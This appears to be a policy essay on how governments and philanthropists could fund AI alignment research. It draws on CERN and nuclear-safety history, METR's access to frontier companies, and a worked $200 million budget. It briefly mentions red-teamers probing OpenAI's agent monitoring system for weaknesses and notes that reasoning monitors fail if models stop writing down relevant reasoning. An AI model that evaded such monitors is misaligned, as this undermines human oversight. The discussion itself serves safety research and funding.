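Physicists had a similar problem after the war, when particle accelerators and research reactors became too expensive for any one university. Nine universities in the north-eastern United States formed a corporation that opened Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1947 with money from the US Atomic Energy Commission. Experiments on an accelerator that Brookhaven started up in 1960 led to three Nobel Prizes in physics. In Europe, twelve countries founded CERN in 1954 and shared the cost according to their national incomes. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

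Visiting physicists propose experiments to a committee, which decides who gets time on the accelerator. Those chosen bring their detectors and go home with data. Brandt could study a closed model similarly. The weights would stay on a guarded computer, and she would send instructions to record or suppress a pattern inside the model and receive the measurements. This would reduce the risk of theft, but someone would still have to check what the measurements revealed, because a competitor can train an imitation on enough of a model's outputs.

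Outside researchers' access to a shared machine depends partly on who runs it. In the 1950s the resident physicists controlled the large accelerator at Berkeley, and outsiders complained that they could get time on it only by working with a resident group. Their complaints helped to shape Fermilab, near Chicago, which a consortium of universities ran from the start to serve visiting researchers. A company that let outside researchers study its model would control access as Berkeley's physicists did, but the outsiders' results might also hurt its sales.

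The comparison with accelerators fails on how long the equipment stays useful. CERN's Proton Synchrotron started up in 1959 and still feeds particles to newer machines, whereas an AI model can be out of date within a year. A public facility would therefore need companies to keep supplying their new models, or enough money to train comparable ones itself.

### Public computing is small but useful

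The main American program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time and data. A government task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The NSF launched a pilot in 2024 that relied partly on company donations, including $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the committee passed a bill in 2024 to establish the resource formally, and members reintroduced it in 2025.

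The NSF is also spending $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, on a set of fully open models for science from the Allen Institute for AI. Alignment researchers may benefit even though the models are meant for other scientists. If the institute releases the training data, as it has with earlier models, researchers can trace a model's behaviour back to the text that produced it.

The British government put £225 million into Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. If it were used only for alignment research, it could give 85 groups like Brandt's 64 chips each all year. That would cover most of the academic alignment research anyone is likely to propose soon, but Isambard-AI also serves medicine, climate science and other fields.

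Companies have far more computing power. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 chips similar to Isambard-AI's at one site in Memphis, enough to do a year of Isambard-AI's work in ten days. One per cent of them would be 2,000 chips, more than a third of Isambard-AI's total, so a small share of company computing could make a big difference to public researchers. No public programme comes close to being able to train a frontier model.

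AI Forge promises university teams "frontier-scale compute and models". According to GovSignals, teams in the first cycle get access through the cloud and don't host anything themselves. They estimate the computing or model credits they need, with no fixed limit per project. This is generous, but it is unclear whether teams will be able to look inside closed models, which some of the challenges require. The rules also exclude national laboratories, although the Department of Energy's laboratories have three of the world's fastest supercomputers. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, has to submit extra forms, which is a burden in a subject with many foreign doctoral students.

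Credits from a company let researchers use a model but don't give them the right to examine it, and the company can stop providing them. Research done on credits also competes with paying customers for computing capacity. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" for research, customers and internal use, and notes that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

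### When the promoter paid for safety research

The Atomic Energy Commission is an example of one organisation both promoting a technology and studying its dangers. A 1954 law required the AEC to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. The AEC also ran the main American research programme on reactor safety.

Engineers worried most about a broken cooling pipe. Without water the fuel could overheat and melt, so reactors had emergency systems to pump more in. Nobody had tested these systems under realistic conditions. In the early 1960s the AEC planned an experimental reactor in Idaho to test them, but the project fell years behind because Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, gave priority to the breeder reactor, a new type that would produce more fuel than it used. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water mostly failed to reach a simulated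 reactor core. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories expressed doubts about the calculations behind its safety rules. The AEC had also withheld a 1965 study of how much damage a severe accident could do, releasing it only in 1973.

That year the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. Congress went further in 1974 and split the agency. Reactor development went to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own research office, took over regulation.

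When the Idaho reactor ran its first nuclear-powered test in 1978, emergency cooling worked better than the official calculations had assumed. The AEC had therefore been largely right about the safety of the systems, but it hadn't been able to prove it, and its critics had good reason to doubt the agency.

Independence didn't solve every problem. A study that the AEC began and the new commission published in 1975 found that small leaks and human error were a greater danger than a large broken pipe. The regulators were slow to act on the finding, and in 1979 the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak that the operators misunderstood. The commission also depended on the Department of Energy's laboratories for many of its experiments, and its research budget shrank in the 1980s. It is hard to say how much the split achieved, because the AEC had already started to reorganise and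 public concern would probably have increased safety spending anyway.

The AI companies are closer to the AEC's position than any government body is, since they build the models and do much of the safety research on them. Government institutes have a milder conflict of interest. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests American models for security risks, but according to the House Science Committee, it is also industry's main government contact for AI testing and is supposed to help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. Britain's AISI belongs to a department that wants the AI industry to grow.

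### What private money does to university research

The economist Tania Babina and her colleagues studied American academics whose narrow fields suddenly lost a large part of their federal funding. They compared how these researchers' output changed after the cuts with the output of researchers whose fields had not lost money. The cuts were temporary and specific to a field, so a decline in the researchers' own work is unlikely to have caused them.

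After a cut in federal funding, researchers published less, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and better cited. Fewer people went on to work in high-technology start-ups. Patents increased, but they were of lower quality on average and companies were more likely to own them. Private money had replaced part of the federal money, and company contracts more often gave the sponsor rights over the results, so the same researchers' work became less open.

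The study measures the effects of losing public money, not of adding company money to a public fund. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project leaves the selection to AISI and doesn't replace a government grant, so it should do much less harm. Such contributions would be dangerous if governments used them as a reason to spend less. Also, most of the scientists in the study didn't work on AI, where companies often protect their advantage through secrecy instead of patents.

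Company funding is also a concern. In medicine, company-funded trials of drugs and devices have results that favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. Sponsors can influence results without changing any data, for example by comparing their product with a weak one. An AI company could similarly pay for tests that its model is likely to pass.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

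METR's work in 2026 is the best evidence of what outsiders can learn with a company's cooperation. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Later in the year, METR's access to Anthropic varied greatly. To test Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten working days with the model and an interview with one member of staff (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. The assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and studied internal data.

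| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | The model, its visible reasoning and 212 benchmark scores | Could edit it | Not stated; METR approved the final text |
| Review of misalignment risks, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it | Nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

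Access allowed METR to check Anthropic's public statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August, when Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. METR was blunter in May, when it said that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because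 it relied on a small staff survey (METR, 2026).

Access at OpenAI was also productive. METR's *Updates* reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, the original plan allowed two days on the premises. That wasn't enough time, and the team could return only because OpenAI invited it back twice.

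The redactions in November show the limits of independent study. METR could state its main conclusions and say where the missing evidence mattered, but readers have to rely on its judgement about evidence they can't see. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern has some basis, since evidence about what speeds up AI research can also help others do it. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

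Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. Companies could then learn from each other's safety work, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is friendly to the companies. She also thinks companies' claims about risk are still too vague to verify. Where evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator with the same access could at least check the first one's reasoning.

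Access has improved since the summer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six employees have this access and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although it used free tokens from Anthropic, and it has raised around $71 million in commitments from other sources. METR therefore looks financially independent, but it still needs Anthropic's consent for access. An arrangement for six trusted people also doesn't help Brandt, who wants to run her own experiments.

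### Does the best work have to happen inside the companies?

Many alignment researchers join frontier companies because they believe they can study models better there. Staff can study a model while it is still in training, see what changed when it began to misbehave, and get a fix into the next version within weeks. Outsiders usually get access to a model only after the company has finished it. Researchers who know how the company trains its models also waste less time on problems that don't arise in that training.

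But working inside a company doesn't guarantee resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent systems. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024 after both leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. Outsiders can't easily check such a pledge because, as Gan points out, safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable.

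The case for working inside a company is strongest for repairing a particular model. It is much weaker for judging whether the model is safe enough to release, because the company has a large financial interest in the answer. The AEC's scientists were competent and had the best equipment, but the public still couldn't rely on the agency's assurances. Insiders are also poorly placed to pursue an approach that would make their employer's methods obsolete.

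Philanthropic funding avoids the company's interest in sales but has its own limits. Coefficient Giving has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that such funders have drawn attention away from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and surveillance, and toward hypothetical catastrophes. Researchers who want grants learn which worries the funder shares. Funders can also have financial ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Good Ventures, invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

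A funder with a narrow outlook can still do good if its prejudices differ from everyone else's. In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation decided that biology needed the methods of physics and chemistry, and the historian Lily Kay has argued that its money steered the subject towards molecules at the expense of other questions. Because of that preference, the foundation paid Perutz's salary from 1939, when most scientists thought finding the structure of haemoglobin was hopeless. Biologists it turned down could then look for a university or government post. An alignment researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving may need access to a frontier model as well as a salary, and the remaining funders may not be able to provide that access.

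## How should a funder divide a budget among the models?

Nobody knows which kind of alignment research will work, so a funder has to decide how many approaches to support at once as well as how to pay for them. Richard Nelson studied the first question at RAND. In 1961 he used a hypothetical fighter aircraft to show that paying two teams to design the same weapon can save money. Scherer (2011) works through his figures in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

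Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design turns out well, and then finishing the aircraft costs another $50 million and takes 20 months. Otherwise it costs $100 million and takes 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million,

and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that both designs are poor falls to 36 per cent, so the expected cost is

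20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million,

and the expected time is 51 months. The second prototype pays for itself. A third saves about four more months but adds $2.8 million.

Scherer points out that Nelson overlooked the cheaper plan of building one prototype and starting another only if the first disappoints. With up to three attempts in turn, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the work takes almost 66 months. That is $7.6 million less than building two prototypes at once, but about 15 months slower. Working in parallel is therefore better if a month's delay costs more than about $510,000.

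Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommended parallel projects mainly for the early, cheap stages of development, when the Air Force wanted a large advance and did not know which design was best. Alignment research in 2026 fits that description well because most projects cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

### Twenty approaches with one mistake in common

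Suppose each approach to alignment has a 5 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n approaches works is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For 20 approaches, that is 64 per cent.

But research groups can all be wrong for the same reason. Twenty groups might build monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and every monitor would fail if models stopped writing down the parts that matter. Suppose there is an even chance that all 20 approaches rest on a false assumption, in which case none can work. If the assumption is true, each has a 10 per cent chance, so each still has a 5 per cent chance overall. The chance that at least one works is now only

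0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.44.

Doubling the number of approaches to 40 raises this to 49 per cent, and no number of approaches can raise it above 50 per cent. It helps more to spread the original 20 across different assumptions, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being false.

| How the 20 approaches are divided | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| All rest on one assumption | 44% |
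| Two assumptions, 10 approaches each | 55% |
| Four assumptions, 5 approaches each | 60% |
| Each rests on its own assumption | 64% |

Twenty approaches split between two assumptions do better than 40 that all share one, and they cost half as much. A funder can't make up for a lack of variety by adding more projects of the same kind.

Scherer warns that an organisation that picks every project will favour certain broad approaches, so the projects are likely to resemble each other. Leaving the choice to scientists may not solve this. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin note in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that the possible approaches to a scientific problem are often public knowledge, so groups that never speak to each other can still choose similar ones. A funder can't measure how likely its projects are to fail together, but it can ask every applicant which assumption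 would make the project fail if it were false, and count how many give the same answer.

Funding only the favourite is risky because favourites change. In December 1941 the atomic bomb's planners ranked centrifuges among the two best ways to separate uranium. Less than a year later, they cancelled the centrifuge plant.

A commenter on the forum post *Uncorrelated bets* argues that a funder should pick the projects with the highest expected value. Investors spread their risks partly because they reinvest their returns, so a bad year lowers their returns in later years, but charitable grants mostly don't produce money to reinvest. In the example, the expected number of successes is one, however the approaches are divided. This argument holds when every success adds about the same value, as with 20 separate security tools. It fails when the first success is worth far more than the next, which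 is probably true of a method that reliably aligns very capable systems.

### A worked budget of $200 million a year

The amounts below are only an example. They assume that a government, or several together, has $200 million a year to spend on alignment and interpretability, about one and a half times the estimated 2026 spending of the British and American programmes described earlier.

| Part of the budget | $ million a year | Awards | Length | Who selects | What renewal depends on |
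|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core grants to institutes | 60 | 6 institutes, $10 million a year each | 7 years, with a review in the sixth | A board from several fields, after interviews | Whether others use the results, and whether the institute has dropped failed work |
| Investigator-led grants | 40 | 100 running, 25 new each year, $400,000 a year each | 4 years | An officer, who reads the reviews but may overrule the average score | What the researcher learned, even if the plan changed |
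| Mission programmes | 40 | 4 programmes, each with 5 teams at $2 million a year | 3 years | One programme manager for each | Results on tests the teams have not seen |
| Computing and access to models | 30 | Shares of about 1,100 chips | 1 year at a time | Technical staff | Use of the previous share |
| Training and posts | 20 | 80 trainees, 25 guaranteed salaries, 2 courses | 4 years for trainees, 10 for salaries | Supervisors for trainees, a panel for salaries | Trainees' progress; the salaries need no renewal |
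| Human studies and checking | 10 | 20 studies with people, 10 repeats of important experiments | 1 to 2 years | A panel with no stake in the results | A new competition each time |

Robustness, the strand with the clearest targets, would get two of the four mission programmes. The other two would go to monitoring AI agents, the part of oversight that researchers can already test in staged settings. Debate and other ways for weak judges to supervise strong systems are less settled, so they would rely on investigator-led grants and studies with human participants.

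Interpretability and theory, which have no agreed measure of success, would get two institutes each, plus whatever funding their researchers win in the open competition. The last two institutes would go to groups from any strand whose approaches share as few assumptions as possible with those of the other four institutes. The board would sometimes have to reject a better group for one with a more distinct approach, and defend that choice.

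An institute with $10 million a year would have about 20 researchers at $500,000 each, including computing and overheads. Its budget would match that of the smallest of the 25 "X-Labs" that Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed in 2025. According to the American Institute of Physics, Watney wanted to give each lab a flexible block grant of $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. The NSF has since adopted the name. OrangeSlices' *Quantum, AI, and next-gen science at center of NSF's new $1.5B initiative* (2026) reports that the agency plans to spend $1.5 billion on X-Labs over a decade, and that teams will work towards milestones. NSF said that a similar earlier scheme, Tech Labs, offered teams "operational autonomy and milestone-based funding". Milestones would do little harm to a robustness lab, but a theory institute would have to make them up.

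The studies with people look expensive beside the other research. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 experiment on how people work with AI. Another put computational work at "less than a thousand dollars per paper". These are two people's estimates, and the lower one can't include salaries or experiments on the scale Brandt needs. Even so, a funder that counts papers per dollar would never pay for a study with people, although oversight depends on what human judges notice and miss. At $300,000 each, the $6 million for such studies would pay for 20 a year.

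Of the $30 million for computing and access, $5 million would pay for staff who negotiate with companies and run a guarded facility for closed models. The other $25 million would buy 10 million chip-hours at $2.50 each, enough for 18 groups like Brandt's to use 64 chips each all year. Most of the 100 grant holders would have to work with much less, which many theorists could do.

The trainees would cost $150,000 each, or $12 million a year. Ten-year posts for 25 people who leave other subjects, at a salary of $240,000 a year, would cost another $6 million a year. That leaves $2 million a year for short courses. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists a grant of about $1.04 million to one such course, which teaches machine learning engineering, so $2 million would fund about two.

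The biggest difficulty with this budget is finding people to run it. It needs 150 leaders: 30 for six institutes with five teams each, 20 for the mission teams, and 100 for the grants. That equals the number assumed for the public research base in the recruitment cost estimate, and philanthropists already employ many of them. Some people could lead a mission team and hold a grant, but the funder would still have to build up over several years.

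Awarding 25 grants a year from the start would do this without creating a funding cliff like NIH's after 2003. The funder could open two institutes a year for three years. Scherer found a similar pattern in a model where each project has a 5 per cent chance of success and the funder wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, stopping as soon as one works. An early success often makes the later projects unnecessary, and in practice their leaders could also learn from the earlier failures.

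### Three years or fifteen?

The value of a month depends on when a funder expects highly capable AI. Here is how the example might change.

| Part of the budget | Main example | Highly capable AI in 3 years | Highly capable AI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core grants to institutes | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Investigator-led grants | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Mission programmes | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Computing and access to models | 30 | 50 | 15 |
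| Training and posts | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Human studies and checking | 10 | 15 | 10 |

With three years left, a new doctoral student would graduate too late and a new institute would spend much of the time hiring. The funder should give core grants to existing groups, shorten its project grants, and limit training to courses for experienced engineers. It should spend more on mission programmes, because monitoring and robustness can help with systems similar to today's. It should also spend more on computing, because AI agents would have to do much of the research, and on checking what those agents produce.

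O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction based on their expert survey. For the next two years, they recommend independent tests of dangerous abilities, tools for overseeing AI, and testbeds for groups of interacting agents. They place larger projects, such as securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software, two to five years out.

With fifteen years, the funder can pay for eight institutes and wait for the trainees. It should commit less to computing, and can rent chips year by year instead, because nobody knows what computing researchers will need in 2036 or what it will cost.

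The main example is roughly midway between the three-year and fifteen-year plans, so it suits a funder who thinks the two timelines about equally likely. There is an argument for leaning towards three years, because a funder who wrongly expects three still has twelve more to train people, while one who wrongly expects fifteen has no time to recover. But a funder who follows five three-year plans in a row will have trained hardly anyone in fifteen years.

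*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends favouring investments that are useful across different timelines, while accepting that many preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest ones. Coefficient Giving hedges by having one team plan for transformative AI within a few years, while its other teams cover a range of dates. A public agency could do the same by giving the mission programmes and the institutes separate directors, so that a change of opinion in one office doesn't disrupt the other.

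### What suits governments, and what suits philanthropists?

Philanthropists can move faster than government agencies. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after the first conversation. The NSF, by contrast, was still collecting comments on Tech Labs in January 2026 and announced X-Labs in May.

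Philanthropists can also make very small, early grants. Manifund, a platform through which individuals give away donors' money, describes one in *Regranting in 2026* (2026). In August 2023 four people gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, the research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund chose this example while raising money, and most of its grants have probably achieved nothing comparable. Because the grants are so small, a funder can accept that most of them will fail.

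Governments handle applications from strangers better than foundations do. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its work. According to the forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could look for projects themselves. NIH's volunteer panels review about 50,000 applications a year. Open competitions are slow, but they give a chance to researchers no foundation has heard of. The investigator-led grants therefore belong with a public agency.

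Philanthropists are no longer short of money for individual organisations. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Governments' advantage in scale lies in resources that many groups share, especially computing and university posts. They also have more authority when asking a company for access to its models.

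Officials who might have to restrict an AI model need evidence from people whom the public doesn't see as dependent on AI companies. Foundations whose donors own shares in those companies are a poor source of funding for that work, but they are well placed to fund research that a government would rather not see, such as a study of faults in the AI systems its army uses.

A public agency can tolerate many small failures, because voters and newspapers rarely notice when an ordinary research grant leads nowhere. If 20 approaches each have a 5 per cent chance of success, a minister should expect about 19 to fail. A failed $70 million institute is much harder to explain to a parliament than to a single donor, so philanthropists should take the early risk on new institutes.

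Philanthropists may not be able to support them forever, because pledges can be withdrawn and shares can lose value. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. But *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Separately, the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its promise to match them were worth an estimated $156 billion on the first day of trading and $144 billion two trading days later. The $12 billion fall would have paid for the example budget for 60 years.

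Researchers have already lost such funding. The FTX Future Fund began supporting AI safety and other causes in February 2022 and collapsed that November, together with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Some grantees never received money they had counted on.

Governments are more permanent, though ministers can change an institute's job, as they did at AISI. Reinhardt suggests combining the two by having the government take over the best institutes that philanthropists have started, as it once took over libraries founded by rich donors. He would also have the government match private donations at between 100 and 1,000 per cent, with a higher rate for organisations that have more donors. In alignment this would work badly at first, because many institutes depend on Coefficient Giving, and matching its grants would give one funder's opinion more weight. Reinhardt also proposes letting researchers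 petition for an organisation to be considered, which would work better for alignment.

Governments could sensibly pay for the open competition, shared computing, training, long-term posts, and mission programmes on systems they use themselves. Philanthropists could pay for fast grants, unpopular ideas, and the first few years of new institutes. The core grants in the example would mostly go to institutes that have already survived their first few years.

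### Warning signs and a cheap test

A funder won't know for a decade or more whether the budget has produced anything important, but it can look for trouble much sooner.

| Part of the budget | Signs of failure within two or three years |
|---|---|
| Core grants to institutes | Nobody outside uses the methods; every team follows the director's approach; the institute has never ended a project |
| Investigator-led grants | Most winners have renamed old projects; proposals that divide the reviewers never win |
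| Mission programmes | Scores rise on the programme's own tests but not on new ones; managers keep lowering the targets and never stop a team |
| Computing and access to models | Chips stand idle, or groups wait months for them; companies offer only old models |
| Training and posts | Supervisors stop doing their own research; nearly all the trainees leave for companies |
| Human studies and checking | Checkers miss errors that someone planted on purpose; nobody changes course after a repeat experiment fails |

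The funder should decide before the first awards what it will do if these things happen, because by the third year many people's jobs will depend on that decision. It should have each part of the budget judged by someone who doesn't run that part, to avoid the cancer virus programme's mistake of letting contractors review one another.

A funder can test investigator-led grants at almost no cost by awarding some of them by lottery. Suppose reviewers agree that 10 applications are outstanding and another 30 are about equally good. The funder pays for the 10 and has money left for 15 of the 30, so it picks those 15 by lottery and follows all 30. Because the winners are chosen at random, any later difference between winners and losers comes from the grant or from luck. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries to choose among acceptable proposals for some of its grants since 2013.

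After four years the funder would have 60 winners and 60 losers to compare. If about half of the losers go on to produce work that other groups use, the grants would have to raise that share by about 25 percentage points for the funder to reliably detect an effect. The funder could easily miss a smaller benefit and would not be able to detect differences in breakthroughs.

A second, more interesting lottery could give all 25 winners each year the same amount of money, but let a randomly chosen half change the subject of their research without asking. The rest would have to keep to their proposals. Judges who don't know which type of grant each scientist had would compare the results. Nobody ran this experiment on the Howard Hughes investigators, though it too would detect only a large difference.

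### The case for a different split

Resolution's founders would probably concentrate the money more. Their *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that companies are winning because they have more resources and get results back faster, and that the answer is a critical mass of excellent researchers in close contact, with plenty of computing. By this reasoning, two institutes with $50 million a year each would achieve more than six small ones and 100 scattered grants, which cost the same in total. That may be true of any single approach, but funding only two institutes would make the field depend on two directors' assumptions. Philanthropists have also already paid for one institute of this kind, so a public funder adds more by supporting what it leaves out.

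A more serious objection is that the field is short of people who can lead teams, not money. If there are only 150 of them and philanthropists will pay for them all, the public budget will mostly raise salaries and move people around. The government could instead spend its whole $200 million on expanding the field's capacity: perhaps $90 million for computing and access, $80 million for training and long-term posts, and $30 million for studies with people and checking results. This is a strong alternative, particularly while philanthropic money is growing fast, but the same few private funders would decide what the newly trained researchers could work on. A funder could begin with this plan and add the open competition as the first trainees finish.

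Finally, taxpayers might ask why they should pay when AI companies cause the problem. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Gan also models who should pay for safety computing, and includes the loss to customers when research delays a new model's services. A small levy would cause little delay. A levy of 0.25 per cent on the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its flotation would have covered the example budget for a year. But income from a levy would rise and fall with the industry, and researchers who depended on it would have a reason to want the industry to grow. A government could avoid this by paying the levy into general funds and setting the research budget separately, though it might then spend the money on something else.
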